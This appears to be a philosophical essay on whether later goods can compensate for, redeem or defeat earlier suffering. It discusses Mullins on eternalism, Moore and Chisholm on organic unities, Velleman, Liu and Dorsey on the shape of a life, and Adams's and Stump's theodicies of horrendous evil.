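Presentists hold that only the present exists. Eternalists hold that all times exist equally, much as Paris and Tokyo both exist although nobody can be in both at once. On their view, "now" just refers to the time at which someone uses it, as "here" refers to the place. Eternalists usually add that people have parts, or stages, at different times.

If presentism is true, the being's bad year no longer exists. Mullins (2014), in *Four-Dimensionalism, Evil, and Christian Belief*, argues that Christians need a view like this. In his example, one stage of a woman called Sally is enjoying a cheeseburger, and another is suffering a terrible evil. For an eternalist, both stages are permanent parts of reality, and God keeps both in existence. Sally may have later stages in heaven, but their happiness does not relieve the stage that suffers. Mullins says the same of the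 Christian martyrs whom Nero burned as torches. Their later parts enjoy the new creation, but their earlier parts are permanently in flames. Mullins concludes that, if eternalism is true, God could at best balance such evils and could not defeat them.

"Defeat" has a different meaning here from the one Adams took from Chisholm. For Mullins, defeat requires God to end the martyrs' suffering, take them out of reach of further horrors and heal them. In Ben Page's version of the argument, an evil is defeated only if it no longer exists. Page replies in *Blocking Evil's Defeat* that the Bible gives this requirement only weak support, and that eternalists can accept other plausible readings of the relevant passages. Hollingsworth disagrees, and thinks the Christian hope that God will eliminate evil has important implications for which times exist.

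Mullins's argument makes eternalism sound worse than it is. If a martyr burned for ten minutes, eternalists think the agony lasted ten minutes. They believe it is always true that the agony occurs at that time, not that it goes on forever. Mullins accepts that eternalism does not make Sally's suffering more intense, and it does not make it longer either.

Mullins also argues that if time is infinitely divisible, Sally has infinitely many suffering stages and infinitely many happy ones, so the good in her life cannot outweigh the evil. But on that assumption, a minute and a century both contain infinitely many instants. Nobody thinks a minute of toothache is as bad as a century of it, because the length of the suffering matters, not the number of instants in it.

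Presentism offers less comfort than it seems to. It remains true that Nero's victims burned, whether or not their burning still exists. Mullins himself thinks that God must heal the martyrs after the fire is out, so it must not be enough that their suffering has ceased to exist. Otherwise every pain would be dealt with the moment it stopped, and nobody would need an apology or a resurrection. And if the bad year counts for nothing because it no longer exists, the forty good years will also count for nothing once they are over.

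Presentism does not explain the bias towards the future either, because on that view neither past nor future pain exists, and we still dread future pain. Hare points out that a theory on which the future exists and the past does not might seem to fit our feelings better, but he knows of no independent reason to believe such a theory.

If anything, eternalism makes the bias look stranger. Hare compares it to standing in a row of soldiers, knowing that one of them has a toothache, and hoping to be south of the pain. In *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit was inclined to think that the passage of time is a myth, and he took this to support caring equally about past and future experiences, whether good or bad.

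### Horkheimer's letter to Benjamin

In 1937 the philosopher Max Horkheimer wrote to the critic Walter Benjamin, a fellow exile from Nazi Germany, objecting to Benjamin's view that the past remains open. Horkheimer wrote that past injustice has happened and is over, and that "the slain are really slain". He argued that anyone who took Benjamin's view entirely seriously would have to believe in the Last Judgment. He added that perhaps only past injustice and suffering are beyond repair, whereas past joys lose much of their value because they do not last. He thought death makes a person's unhappiness permanent, but not their happiness.

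Benjamin copied the passage into his notes and replied beneath it that history is a form of remembrance as well as a science, and that remembrance can make finished suffering unfinished. He admitted that this was theology, but thought the experience of remembering prevents us from understanding history entirely without theology. In *On the Concept of History*, he gave the idea a political form, arguing that people who struggle against their rulers today call into question the victories of past rulers.

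Benjamin and Horkheimer could both be right, because remembering the dead is different from compensating them. Later generations who remember a massacre can keep a demand for justice alive and reject the killers' account of it. Benjamin therefore has a good reply to anyone who says that past injustice no longer concerns us. But remembrance does not give the people who died anything they can enjoy, and Horkheimer seems right that only something like the Last Judgment could. His pessimism depends on the victims being dead, however, and not just on their suffering being past, because a survivor whose suffering is over can still receive something.

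### Unalterable and uncompensated

Nobody can change a past event, good or bad. But a borrower can repay a loan without changing the fact that it was made. In the same way, a later good may compensate the being for its bad year without changing anything about that year.

The step from "nobody can undo this suffering" to "nothing can compensate for it" needs another premise. Schopenhauer's claim that pleasure cannot make up for pain at a different time would be enough if it were true, and so would the claim that only removing an evil can make up for it. In particular cases, it would be enough that the victim is dead and can receive nothing more. Each of these premises needs its own defence, and the fact that the past cannot be changed does not provide one. Compensation cannot be changed either once it has happened. If the being has received the 10 extra units that bring it up to its baseline,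 nothing that happens later can change the fact that it received them.

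## Can later events change what earlier suffering was worth?

So far, the bad year has counted for −10 whatever followed it, and the question has been whether later good could make up for that amount. Some philosophers think this leaves out how the parts of a life are connected. If the being learned something from its bad year and built the next forty years on it, they would say the year counts less against its life than an equally painful year that led to nothing. The later years would then defeat some of the suffering, meaning that they would make it count less without adding any happiness to offset it.

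### Moore on wholes and parts

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman, 2015) recounts Moore's first example, the consciousness of a beautiful object. Moore thought that the object and bare consciousness each have little value alone, but that being conscious of something beautiful has great value.

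In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, Moore distinguishes a thing's value *as a whole* from its value *on the whole*. The value as a whole arises only from the combination of the parts. The value on the whole is this value plus the values of the parts.

Moore illustrates this with retributive punishment, which combines two evils, a crime and the criminal's pain. Suppose that the crime is worth −10 and the pain −6, but that the pain is a fitting response to the crime, which gives the combination a value of +11 as a whole. Its value on the whole, the sum of all three, is then −5, which is less bad than either evil alone. Once the crime has happened, adding the pain would improve things. Moore thought that such combinations might exist, but he saw no reason to believe that any are good on the whole.

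Moore reached a similar conclusion about compassion, which he thought admirable in itself. Nobody can feel compassion without thinking of suffering, but the suffering can be imaginary, as when an audience pities King Lear. When the suffering is real, he held, it is always bad enough to make the whole situation bad, however good the pity. He accepted that theodicies could appeal to organic unity in principle, but he thought that an ideal world would contain no actual evil and that no theodicy had justified even the smallest evil in this one.

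### Balancing off and defeating

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm developed Moore's principle into an account of defeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* illustrates defeated badness with a person who feels pain at the thought of having behaved badly. The pain is bad, but it is a fitting response to bad behaviour. Even if the situation contains nothing good that could balance off the pain, the whole may be less bad than the pain alone would be, and it may even be good.

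Lemos (1994), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, quotes Chisholm's formal definition. In plain words, a whole defeats some of the badness of a part if the part is worse than the whole and no good part outside the bad one is better than the whole. The second condition rules out ordinary balancing. In the running example, the bad year is worth −10 and the life +30, so the first condition is met. But the forty good years are worth +40, which is better than the life, so they balance off the suffering without defeating any of it.

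If the life defeated all the badness of that year, it would be worth +40. The good years would no longer be better than the whole, so Chisholm's definition would count this as defeat. But if the life defeated only half of the badness, it would be worth +35, which is still less than the good years, so the definition would oddly imply that no defeat had occurred.

In Zimmerman's example of a whole that defeats a good part, John is pleased that Mary is in pain. Suppose that his being pleased is worth +5, that his being pleased *at Mary's pain* is worth −10, and that nothing else in the situation has any value. In Moore's terms, the situation is worth −15 as a whole and −10 on the whole. Zimmerman distinguishes three degrees of defeat. A whole mitigates the value of a good part if the whole is good but less good than the part, nullifies it if the whole is not good, and inverts it if the whole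 is bad, as in John's case.

The same distinctions apply to suffering. Suppose Jane suffers at the thought of Mary's pain, and Jane's suffering would be worth −5 by itself. The table gives an example of each degree of defeat. Its numbers are invented, except for Zimmerman's +5 and −10.

| | Whole containing a pleasure worth +5 | Whole containing suffering worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | +2 | −2 |
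| Nullification | 0 | 0 |
| Inversion | −10 | +10 |

With mitigation, the suffering still makes things worse, but by less than it would have alone. Only inversion makes it better for the whole, including the suffering, to exist than not to exist.

Inversion would be especially useful to a theodicist. An all-powerful God would not need evil as a *means* to anything good. But *Organic Unities*, a short overview by Heathwood, points out that a bad part could be necessary to a better whole in a stronger sense. Without that part it would not be the same whole, so even God could not have one without the other. Chisholm claimed only that the world's evils might be parts of this kind. He thought a wise theodicist who was asked whether they are in fact defeated would answer "that he doesn't know".

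All these values concern how good the world is. Zimmerman notes that malicious pleasure could make John better off while making the world worse. Similarly, Jane's compassion might improve the world but leave her worse off. For suffering to be defeated *for the sufferer*, the relevant whole is the sufferer's own life, judged by how good it is for them. Adams requires this kind of defeat for horrendous evils.

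### Does a pain have a value apart from its context?

Zimmerman doubts that malicious pleasure is an organic unity. The missing −15 might belong to a part that nobody has counted, such as John's having an inappropriate emotion, but Zimmerman prefers to deny that John's being pleased was worth +5. The description "John is pleased" could apply to someone who enjoys a friend's success or an enemy's injury. Zimmerman thinks a state described so thinly has no value, good, bad or neutral, and calls it "evaluatively inadequate". If something is good, we should welcome it for its own sake, and he finds nothing to welcome when John enjoys Mary's pain. If the only part that was supposed to have value has none, the value of the whole does not differ from the sum of the values of its parts in the way Moore had in mind.

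Lemos replied that this misapplies the method of judging a state by itself. Zimmerman gives "John is pleased" no value because the pleasure could be innocent or malicious, which brings back the context we were supposed to ignore. Lemos also argued that we would prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being in pain even if we knew nothing else about them, so both states must have some value. Zimmerman answered that we prefer John's being pleased only for the sake of the more specific pleasure it must belong to. Other critics have called it "evaluative schizophrenia" to regard the pleasure as good and the malicious pleasure as bad. In *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* (2019), Lemos argues that this charge is no good reason to abandon organic unities.

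Zimmerman's objection is less convincing for suffering, as he partly concedes. He once treated compassion in the same way as malicious pleasure. He now grants, for the sake of argument, that the intensity and duration of Jane's pain are enough to make it bad, whatever it is about. But he suggests that her compassion also contains a good part, her having an appropriate emotion, which counterbalances the pain. Her suffering would then be balanced off, not defeated. Zimmerman admits that he has no argument that the values of the parts match the value of the whole in this way.

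His concession seems right. If we hear that someone was in agony for an hour, we can think it was bad without knowing the cause or the outcome. A defender of defeat should therefore accept that the suffering was bad in itself and argue that it can still count for less within a larger whole.

### Misfortunes that later success redeems

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, applies this idea to the parts of a life. He describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then moves through early struggles to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through disasters in midlife to a miserable old age. Every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so both have the same total momentary wellbeing. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is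 better.

Velleman does not think this is because happiness matters more when it comes later. A politician might spend years in obscurity and then either win high office or win the lottery and retire. Both might raise his wellbeing equally, but the election would make his earlier efforts a good investment, while the lottery win would make them superfluous. Velleman says the election changes the *meaning* of those years. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) interprets a change in an event's meaning as a change in what we can truthfully say about its worth and which emotions about it are appropriate. Once elected, the politician can truthfully say that his efforts were worthwhile.

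Velleman makes the same point about misfortune. Suppose two people suffer the same tragedy. One learns a lesson from it, and the other gains just as much from reading an encyclopedia. If wellbeing just adds up, they have done equally well. Velleman thinks the encyclopedia reader has only offset the loss, whereas the other person's misfortune is "not just offset but redeemed". He also compares two lives that each include ten troubled years of marriage. In the first, the marriage ends in divorce and a happy second marriage follows. In the second, the troubled years lead to happiness in the same marriage. The bad years are equally bad in both lives, but they become the foundation of the later happiness only in the second.

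A note in the essay connects this view to Moore's organic wholes. Velleman thinks that how well a life goes is a separate dimension of welfare from how well its moments go, and that animals such as cows have only momentary welfare.

If redemption is possible, it gives a being a second way to reach its baseline, without extra happiness. If the forty good years would have come anyway, adding up wellbeing leaves the being 10 below its baseline of 40, and only extra happiness can close the gap. But if its later life fully redeemed the bad year, that year would no longer count against the life, which would be worth 40. Velleman would not accept this arithmetic, because he denies that any formula can calculate the value of a life from momentary wellbeing.

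Velleman's view also allows later events to make earlier suffering count for *more*. If the being had endured its bad year for the sake of a cause, and the cause then failed, the suffering would have been for nothing. He thinks that no amount of happiness can offset some unfortunate turns in a life story.

### Are improving lives better only because of their effects?

The philosopher Fred Feldman defends an additive view, on which a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments. *Organic Unities* summarises his explanation of why improving lives seem better. Improvement tends to have good effects, and decline tends to make people miserable. These effects may influence our judgement even when an example specifies that two lives contain the same total wellbeing. A later work also called *Well-Being and Time* similarly proposes adding up the good in a life and subtracting the bad, and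 counting a life's narrative only when it affects our experience.

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, tries to remove these effects from a comparison of two lives. One is that of O. J. Simpson, the American football star whose reputation collapsed after a murder trial and who later went to prison for another crime. The other is that of J. O. Nospmis, an invented mirror image who begins with crime and prison and ends as a celebrated basketball coach. Dorsey supposes that Simpson cares about being in prison but not at all about having once been better off, and still thinks that Nospmis's life contains something good that Simpson's lacks. A reviewer of the paper found Simpson's supposed indifference far-fetched. An additive theorist could agree, and add that our intuitions about such an unusual person may still reflect how decline affects everyone else.

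Velleman also objects that, on an additive view, an unhappy childhood permanently lowers the best total a person can reach, yet after reading the opening chapters of a biography, we don't think the subject is already "fifteen years in the hole". This argument seems weaker to me than his examples. The additive view does imply that the being's bad year lowers the best total it can reach, but that reduction is just the 10-unit gap between its life and its baseline. And it doesn't seem absurd that someone who suffered terribly as a child lost something that no ordinary success will restore.

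Philosophers who reject the additive view disagree about what makes improvement valuable. Joshua Glasgow, whom Dorsey quotes, holds that gains in wellbeing are good in themselves and losses are bad in themselves. On this view, the being would benefit from its climb from −10 to +1, as well as from the happy years that followed. Any suffering would bring some good with it, as long as things later improved.

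Dorsey objects with several cases in which the order of events seems irrelevant:

- A man enjoys a football game on Friday and is hung over for the rest of the weekend. In another version, he is hung over first and enjoys a game on Sunday.
- Two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that give them nothing but sensory pleasure. The pleasure gradually rises for one and falls for the other.
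- The baseball manager Jack McKeon had his greatest success in his seventies, and the football player John Riggins had his at thirty-three.

Dorsey does not think the improving version is better in any of these cases. Glasgow accepts that an improving weekend is better, but it is hard to believe that the order matters for the machines. Dorsey concludes that an upward trend is only a *sign* of something else valuable, such as success in a long-term project. Suffering therefore does not become less significant just because better times follow it.

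Two other accounts explain our preference for improving lives without appealing to defeat. *Growth and the Shape of a Life* (Dunkle 2021) argues that growth is a valuable feature of a life and redemption is not. Clark's *Narrative, Self-Realization, and the Shape of a Life* also denies that narrative is what matters. If the being became wiser or more capable through its bad year, Dunkle could count that growth as a further good, which might outweigh some of the suffering, but the bad year would still count fully against the life.

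### What the suffering has to contribute

A misfortune may cause something good without being redeemed by it. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, imagines Ayumi, who leaves her family and friends to become a songwriter in Los Angeles. After eight years, she is still unknown and works part-time in a coffee shop, where she meets Sergio. They build a lasting relationship around their shared love of the outdoors. Without her sacrifices for music, she would never have met him. But the relationship has nothing to do with music, and Liu thinks it does not redeem those sacrifices.

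In another case, Ding's marriage fails because he is passive-aggressive whenever he and his wife disagree. After the divorce he realises this and learns to handle conflict better, which helps him succeed at work. Liu thinks this success redeems the failed marriage because a lesson connects the two. In Liu's account, redemption requires a connecting factor, such as a lesson or a skill, that reflects what caused the earlier event or what made it bad. The factor must also be either indispensable to the later good or part of what makes that later event good.

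Liu does not require the misfortune to be the *only* way to learn the lesson. Ding might have learned the same thing from a frank friend, without years of unhappiness in the marriage. His later success could therefore redeem the marriage without giving him any reason to be glad he entered it.

Liu's account covers people's mistakes and chosen sacrifices. It sets aside misfortunes that happen to people, because it is unclear whether someone can redeem an event they were not responsible for. Liu believes they can, but leaves the full defence for another paper. Velleman already includes grave illnesses and freak accidents among the misfortunes we value learning from. Someone might learn patience from a long illness and become a better parent because of it. But much suffering teaches nothing. Someone who has spent a night with a kidney stone, for example, may feel relieved afterwards but have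 learned nothing they can use.

Liu also offers the kind of formula that Velleman rejected. In it, redemption reduces the weight of a bad event in the value of a life, much as some exams can count less than others toward a final grade. Suppose that Ben's past alcoholism was worth −50. He can now take a job at a prestigious law firm, worth +50, or a job helping young people with addictions, worth +30. Simple addition gives him a total of 0 with the law firm and −20 with the other job. But if helping young people fully redeems his alcoholism, the −50 drops out and the total for that job is +30. Liu concludes that Ben could be prudent to choose it.

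Whether Ben's choice is good for him depends on whether later events can redeem earlier suffering. He gives up 20 units of future wellbeing, and his years of drinking remain as they were, so an additive theorist would say that he has made himself worse off. He may have excellent *moral* reasons to help young people with addictions, and those reasons could explain why we admire his choice without implying that it makes his own life better.

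Liu considers treating redemption as a bonus added to the value of a life, but rejects this because it would give people a reason to create misfortunes in order to redeem them. Suppose that redeeming the bad year earned the being a bonus of 15. Its total would rise from 30 to 45, which is 5 more than if it had never suffered. If redemption only reduces the weight of the bad year, the best possible total is 40, the same as if it had never suffered. Later events could then, in Zimmerman's terms, mitigate or nullify the badness of suffering, but not invert it. This is close to Moore's view that real evils are never part of an ideal world.

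### Is the painful moment any less bad?

Velleman and Liu agree that redemption does not improve the past moment itself. Velleman grants that when a person's early hopes come true, the later good years may make up for the hardship, but he thinks they change only what the hard years contribute to the life as a whole.

Dorsey thinks that later events may affect the value of the moment too. Suppose that a man wanders into a theatre and by some accident wins the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best college football player. He gains something, but the moment is surely better for a player who has trained for it for years. So a moment's value may depend on its relations to other times. If the same is true of suffering, the bad year may have been less bad than −10 all along, because of what it would lead to. The value of a life could then still be the simple sum of the values of its moments. Campbell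 reaches a partly similar conclusion in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, which is that one kind of shape can be good or bad for us at particular moments.

Dorsey thinks the choice between his approach and Velleman's matters little, because both would rank whole lives in the same order. But the approaches differ on how badly off someone is while they suffer. The value of winning a trophy plausibly depends on effort, since a prize is supposed to reward achievement, but how bad intense pain is does not seem to depend on anything that happens decades later. Even a prisoner who despairs because the struggle looks hopeless feels the same despair whether or not the struggle eventually succeeds. Velleman's view is more plausible for suffering of this kind.

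According to Liu, Dunkle poses a dilemma for people who believe in redemption. If they say that a redeemed misfortune was not really bad for the person, they play down hardship and may even excuse oppression. If they say that it was bad at the time but not bad for the life, they need to explain why anyone should prefer the second judgement to the first. Liu replies that nobody has to choose between the two judgements, because a bad year can be terrible for someone while it lasts and still take little away from their life as a whole.

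That reply works if "how bad was it for the being?" can have two answers. The additive theorist can still ask what the second answer adds, since redemption leaves every moment of the life as good or as bad as it was. Velleman answers that people care about how their lives go as well as how each moment feels. Someone who cares about how their life goes has a reason to want their suffering to lead to something, though a person in the middle of a bad year may have a more urgent reason to want the suffering to stop.

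## Can the worst suffering be made good within the victim's own life?

Most of the misfortunes that Velleman and Liu discuss leave people able to learn something and start again. Someone broken by torture may not be able to do either. Adams, an Episcopal priest and philosopher, believed that God could defeat even such suffering within the victim's own life.

### Horrendous evils

Adams calls an evil horrendous if doing or suffering it gives everyone a reason to doubt whether the person's life could be a great good to them on the whole. Her examples include torture that aims to destroy someone's personality, slow death by starvation, the Nazi death camps, having to choose which of one's children terrorists will kill, and accidentally killing the people one loves best.

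Adams's examples of horrendous evils all threaten to ruin a life. Pain alone does not make an evil horrendous, and the truck driver who runs over his own child may be physically unhurt. Which evils threaten to ruin a life depends partly on the person, because people differ in what they can bear. Adams gives great weight to how a life has seemed to the person living it, but she thinks that person can be mistaken, since habitual complainers can make the worst of a good situation.

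A horror gives us a reason to think a life is ruined, but something else may counter that reason. Suppose the being in the running example spent its bad year in a death camp. Simple addition would still give its life a total of +30. Adams would say that the horror threatens to *engulf* the forty mildly happy years, so that they no longer make the life good for the being.

### Why a better world is not enough

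Theodicists often look for some good that the world as a whole gains from its evils, such as a perfect balance of crime and punishment. Adams asks whether such goods would help the people in her examples. A mother who has eaten her own infant would have no less reason to wish she had never been born if she learned that this was part of the best possible world. If a prisoner breaks under torture and turns traitor, torturing the torturer would not make the prisoner's life any more worthwhile, and it would give the torturer a new reason to doubt that their own life was good.

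Adams also borrows a device from Rawls. She imagines people who must decide whether to enter a world as a human being without knowing which human being they will be. She argues that the rational choice would be to refuse if the world's all-powerful ruler left horrors undefeated in the lives of those who suffered them. This depends on how cautious the choosers are. If horrors were rare and most lives were excellent, someone willing to take risks might reasonably accept, though the gamble would still go terribly for the people who lost it.

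Many Christians accept that God does not ensure a good life for everyone. Adams does not share this view. She thinks they can hold it consistently, but only if they admit that human life is a bad bet.

### How God could defeat a horror

Adams is convinced that no collection of earthly goods could balance off the worst horrors, let alone defeat them. She therefore turns to a good that only religious believers recognise. In Christian belief God is infinitely good, and seeing God face to face would be better for someone than any earthly good. Adams calls this good incommensurate with earthly goods and evils, meaning it is too great to measure on the same scale. If the being from the death camp came to enjoy it, the vision of God would engulf the horror, which would then no longer overwhelm the rest of its life.

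That would already make the being's life a great good to it. But heaven would only have followed the horror, and the being might still wish it had not lived through its year in the camp. Adams thinks God would go further, because people look for meaning in their lives and horrors threaten to destroy that meaning. To defeat a horror, God would have to make it part of the victim's relationship with God. Adams sketches several ways this might happen.

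The victim might come to identify with Christ, whom Christians believe to be God and who died by crucifixion. Their pain would be separate, but similar enough for each to know what it was like for the other. God might also thank the victim. The medieval English mystic Julian of Norwich described God welcoming people to heaven with the words "Thank you for all your suffering". She believed that being thanked this way would bring more joy than all human pain could merit.

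Adams's most speculative suggestion is that suffering may itself be a glimpse of God's inner life, perhaps because God suffers too. Victims would not usually realise this at the time, just as someone from the city may see a brown patch in the distance without realising it is a cow.

The idea that God thanks victims for their suffering is less convincing, because we normally thank people for something they have done or given, and a child who starves to death has usually done nothing for anyone by starving. The idea that suffering is a glimpse of God has a worse problem. Adams suggests that such glimpses may become less obscure as the suffering becomes more intense. If so, a torturer who increased the pain would be improving the victim's view of God. Identifying with Christ avoids both problems, because it requires only that his suffering was like the victim's.

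For Adams, the victim must also recognise what God has done. Timpe and Cobb (2017), in *Disability and the Theodicy of Defeat*, explain that Adams distinguishes objective from recognised meaning. A connection with a great enough good could defeat a horror objectively even if the victim never knew about it. But Adams thinks that for God to be good to victims, they must come to see at least some of the meaning and make it their own.

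In Adams's view, victims do not need to learn why God permitted the horror. She compares them to a two-year-old who has heart surgery. The child cannot understand why its mother allows the operation, but her care and presence convince the child of her love. The comparison is imperfect, because the child can feel its mother's presence during the ordeal, whereas Adams accepts that people mostly do not recognise horrors as experiences of God, so for them the comfort would come only afterwards.

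Adams aims to show that belief in a good God is consistent with the existence of horrors. She does not try to prove that heaven exists. She admits that some of her ideas, such as one person feeling another's pain, need more philosophical work.

### Does this lose sight of the horror?

In later work, Adams described her approach as a logic of compensation. She agreed with the philosopher D. Z. Phillips that it is a moral failure to defend God by treating horrors as necessary for greater goods. She also criticised philosophers who appeal to reasons beyond human understanding for setting aside what we already know about how terrible these evils are. In *On Letting Go of Theodicy*, Gleeson (2015) argues that the same criticisms apply to Adams's own position. Adams expects victims eventually to see their horrors as points of contact with God and to stop wishing they had never suffered them. Gleeson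 thinks that she, too, loses sight of the moral reality of what happened.

Adams had answered a similar worry from Stewart Sutherland, who commented on her original paper in 1989. She wrote that saying God has defeated a horror does not imply that it was not horrendous, not unjust or "not so bad after all".

Joshua Thurow also defended Adams against this charge, and Gleeson replied in *Horrendous Evil and the Loving God* (2022). Gleeson argues that Adams conceded, in her response to Phillips, that theodicy is dissociated from moral reality, and that her appeal to compensation overlooks this. In one of his examples, a person tortures someone on Monday for the sake of greater goods. He notes that a later change of heart would have to include remorse for the torture. A perfectly good God would presumably have nothing to feel remorse about, so God's kindness to the victim in heaven would be unlike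 a reformed torturer's.

Adams's reply to Sutherland works better for victims than for perpetrators. A survivor can stop wishing her own suffering away without thinking any better of what her torturers did. But Adams's account also covers people who *commit* horrors, and she expects that nobody in heaven will wish away any intimate encounter with God. If the torture was such an encounter for the torturers too, they would not wish it undone, and they would seem to fail to recognize how bad it was. Adams could avoid this by accepting that perpetrators might still wish they had acted differently, even after God has made their lives good.

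The compensation may also be too small. Adams hopes that everyone will enjoy intimacy with God, including people who never went through a horror. The only extra good that victims receive comes from making the horror part of that relationship, and a closer identification with Christ may seem too little for a year in a death camp.

One way to strengthen the account is to suppose that the suffering also helps to unite people in love, or serves some similar purpose. Victims who later accepted this could see themselves as martyrs of a kind, although they did not choose to suffer. Their suffering would then have a point. But the account would be harder to distinguish from the idea that God uses some people's horrors to benefit others, which Adams wanted to avoid.

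### The life that might have been

Asking what victims would have received anyway raises the baseline problem again. Adams requires the victim's life to be a great good on the whole, but not as good as it would have been without the horror. A life could therefore meet her standard and still fall short of full compensation. The philosopher Eleonore Stump has tried to close this gap.

In *The defeat of heartbreak*, Cleveland and Cleveland describe Stump's earlier account, which follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. On this account, a benefit can defeat suffering if it goes mainly to the sufferer, outweighs the good of avoiding the suffering and, given the circumstances, is best gained through the suffering. This sense of "defeat" is looser than Adams's because it does not require an organic unity.

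Stump adds that the benefit must address what the sufferer cared about. Cleveland and Cleveland describe her example of Mary of Bethany, whose brother Lazarus dies. Suppose that, contrary to the Gospel story, Jesus comforts Mary but does not bring Lazarus back to life. Her grief may bring her closer to God, which Stump considers the greatest good a person can have. But Mary would still long for her brother and be torn between accepting the loss and wanting it undone. She could resolve the conflict by ceasing to care about him, but Stump rejects this "stern-minded" solution as inhuman. Stump thinks a loving God would satisfy Mary's desire in some form.

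Even when a benefit meets all these conditions, there may still be something to grieve over. *The problem with the problem of mourning* (Vicens, 2025) discusses Stump's example of Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery in the United States and helped others escape. Stump believes the excellence of Tubman's life defeated her suffering. But Tubman received no education as a child, and Stump asks what she might have been if she had learned to read. Her suffering may have been the best route to that excellence in a world that already contained human sin, but in a world without sin she might have had equally great goods without that suffering. Stump calls this the problem of mourning. Even if God was justified in allowing evil, creation may be a sad version of what it could have been.

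Stump answers with the *felix culpa*, or happy fault, the old Christian idea that the world is better because humanity fell into sin. Christians believe that Christ revealed God's love most fully by accepting suffering on the cross. If people become most like God by sharing in this kind of love, they may be able to become their best selves only in a world with suffering.

Stump tests the idea on Mary Magdalene, whom she takes to be the same person as Mary of Bethany, and on Peter, who betrayed Christ. As Vicens explains Stump's reading, shame and grief led both of them to love Christ more deeply, and neither reproached him for failing to spare them. Stump claims only that such a story could be true of every human life.

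This claim is much stronger than Adams's. It requires that the bad year make the being's life worth *more* than its baseline of 40, which is the kind of defeat Zimmerman calls inversion.

Vicens doubts that the examples support it. Mary and Peter seem devoted to Christ from their first meetings with him, and there is little reason to think they would have loved him less had they suffered less. Vicens also cites Michelle Panchuk's argument that severe suffering does not tend to produce the psychological wholeness that closeness to God requires.

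Vicens's main objection is that Stump's God has a reason to prefer that people sin. In the usual free will defence, God wants people to be free, and their sins are an unwelcome side effect. In Stump's account, sin is more like a means, because people cannot reach their best state without it. Stump replies that God loves every creature and so does not want anyone to do evil. But in her retelling, Christ could have prevented Peter's betrayal and did not, because Peter would have been a lesser person without it. Vicens compares such a God to someone who cheers on evildoers from the sidelines, and would rather believe that God grieves over what happened to Tubman.

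Stump's answer also seems to make some suffering valuable in itself. If suffering were only a means to someone's best self, God could erase every memory of it once they had become that self, and they would be just as glorious. They could then still regret that they had to suffer. To remove this regret, Stump has to make the suffering *part* of what is glorious about them, and she does describe wounds and scars this way. But if suffering in union with Christ is part of our highest good, we have a reason to seek it for its own sake, and it is harder to explain why we should mourn or relieve it.

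Stump denies that suffering by itself is good in any way. The idea of organic unity, that a bad part can be necessary to a better whole, gives her a partial defence. But anyone able to bring about that whole would still have a reason to bring about the suffering in it, so Vicens's objection would remain.

### Lives that nobody can rank

We have reason to mourn a life if it would have been better without the suffering. Stump tries to show that it would have been worse without it, but we would also have no such reason if the two lives were equally good, or if they were incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Adams uses "incommensurate" differently, for a good that far surpasses all others, but her idea can help to explain why some lives would be impossible to rank.

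A life is redeemed, in the sense used here, if all its experiences, including the suffering, eventually become part of the person's relationship with God. On this proposal, every redeemed life gets its value from the same infinite good, and we cannot rank one above another, although any of them is better than any unredeemed life. A redeemed life that included a death camp would be different from one that didn't, but it would not be worse, even though the suffering, considered alone, would still be bad.

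This leaves a "preference problem". If God is wholly good to someone, that person should have a life they would ultimately prefer when thinking perfectly clearly. But a person thinking clearly would surely prefer a redeemed life without suffering to one with it. If so, God has not been wholly good to anyone who suffered.

One reply is that rationality does not require choosing one incommensurate option over another. Someone may prefer apples to oranges without thinking that apples are better. Preferences between lives likewise depend on personality and history, which would have been different in a different life. A camp survivor cannot easily know what she would want if she had had different friends and concerns.

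A bolder reply is that she has no preference between whole lives that would stay the same whichever life she lived. If so, no life would count as the one she preferred, and God would only need to ensure that she was eventually content with the life she had.

These replies are most plausible for lives that differ in many ways, but they do not work for lives that differ only in a stretch of useless pain. Suppose the being's forty later years, its relationships and its closeness to God would have been the same without the bad year. It would not need to imagine being a different person to prefer the life without that year, and that life seems plainly better. If an infinite good made such lives impossible to rank, escaping a horror would not make life better for people on their way to heaven, which is very hard to believe.

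### How much depends on God

Vicens describes another way to stop mourning, which works even if the lives being compared can be ranked. A couple lose a baby and, because of this loss, decide to have another child. They may not think they are better off than if the first baby had lived. But they love the child they have, and their joy in that child may eventually eclipse their grief. They can then be glad of their life without having been fully compensated for the loss.

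This example doesn't require God, and neither does a case Adams uses to illustrate defeat. Timpe and Cobb quote her description of two soldiers, Ralph and Sam, who become friends in the trenches. They would not have enlisted if they had known how bad the war would be, and they never want to go through anything like it again. But they do not wish it away, because what they endured together has become part of one of the most valuable relationships in their lives. This is closer to defeat than the couple's case, because the soldiers' ordeal is part of what their friendship means to them, while the baby's death only led the couple to have another child.

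Ralph and Sam had to survive and have time for their friendship to grow, but they did not need an infinite good or a life after death. A person can therefore integrate a horror into a relationship, and recognise what the horror has come to mean, within an ordinary human life.

Some of the ways Adams thinks God could defeat horrors have human counterparts. Survivors of the same kind of abuse can identify with one another, much as she imagines a victim identifying with Christ. People can thank someone who suffered for their sake, such as a firefighter who was burned while rescuing them. But this gratitude requires that the suffering helped someone, and much suffering helps nobody.

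The infinite good matters most for Adams's claim that God can overcome *every* horror. Without it, we would have to ask in each case whether the later goods were great enough. Adams thinks they could never be great enough to overcome horrific evils, but she offers little argument for this beyond siding with Dostoevsky's character Ivan Karamazov, who protests against the suffering of children. The case of Ralph and Sam suggests that friendship can sometimes be enough, at least in the survivors' own view of their lives.

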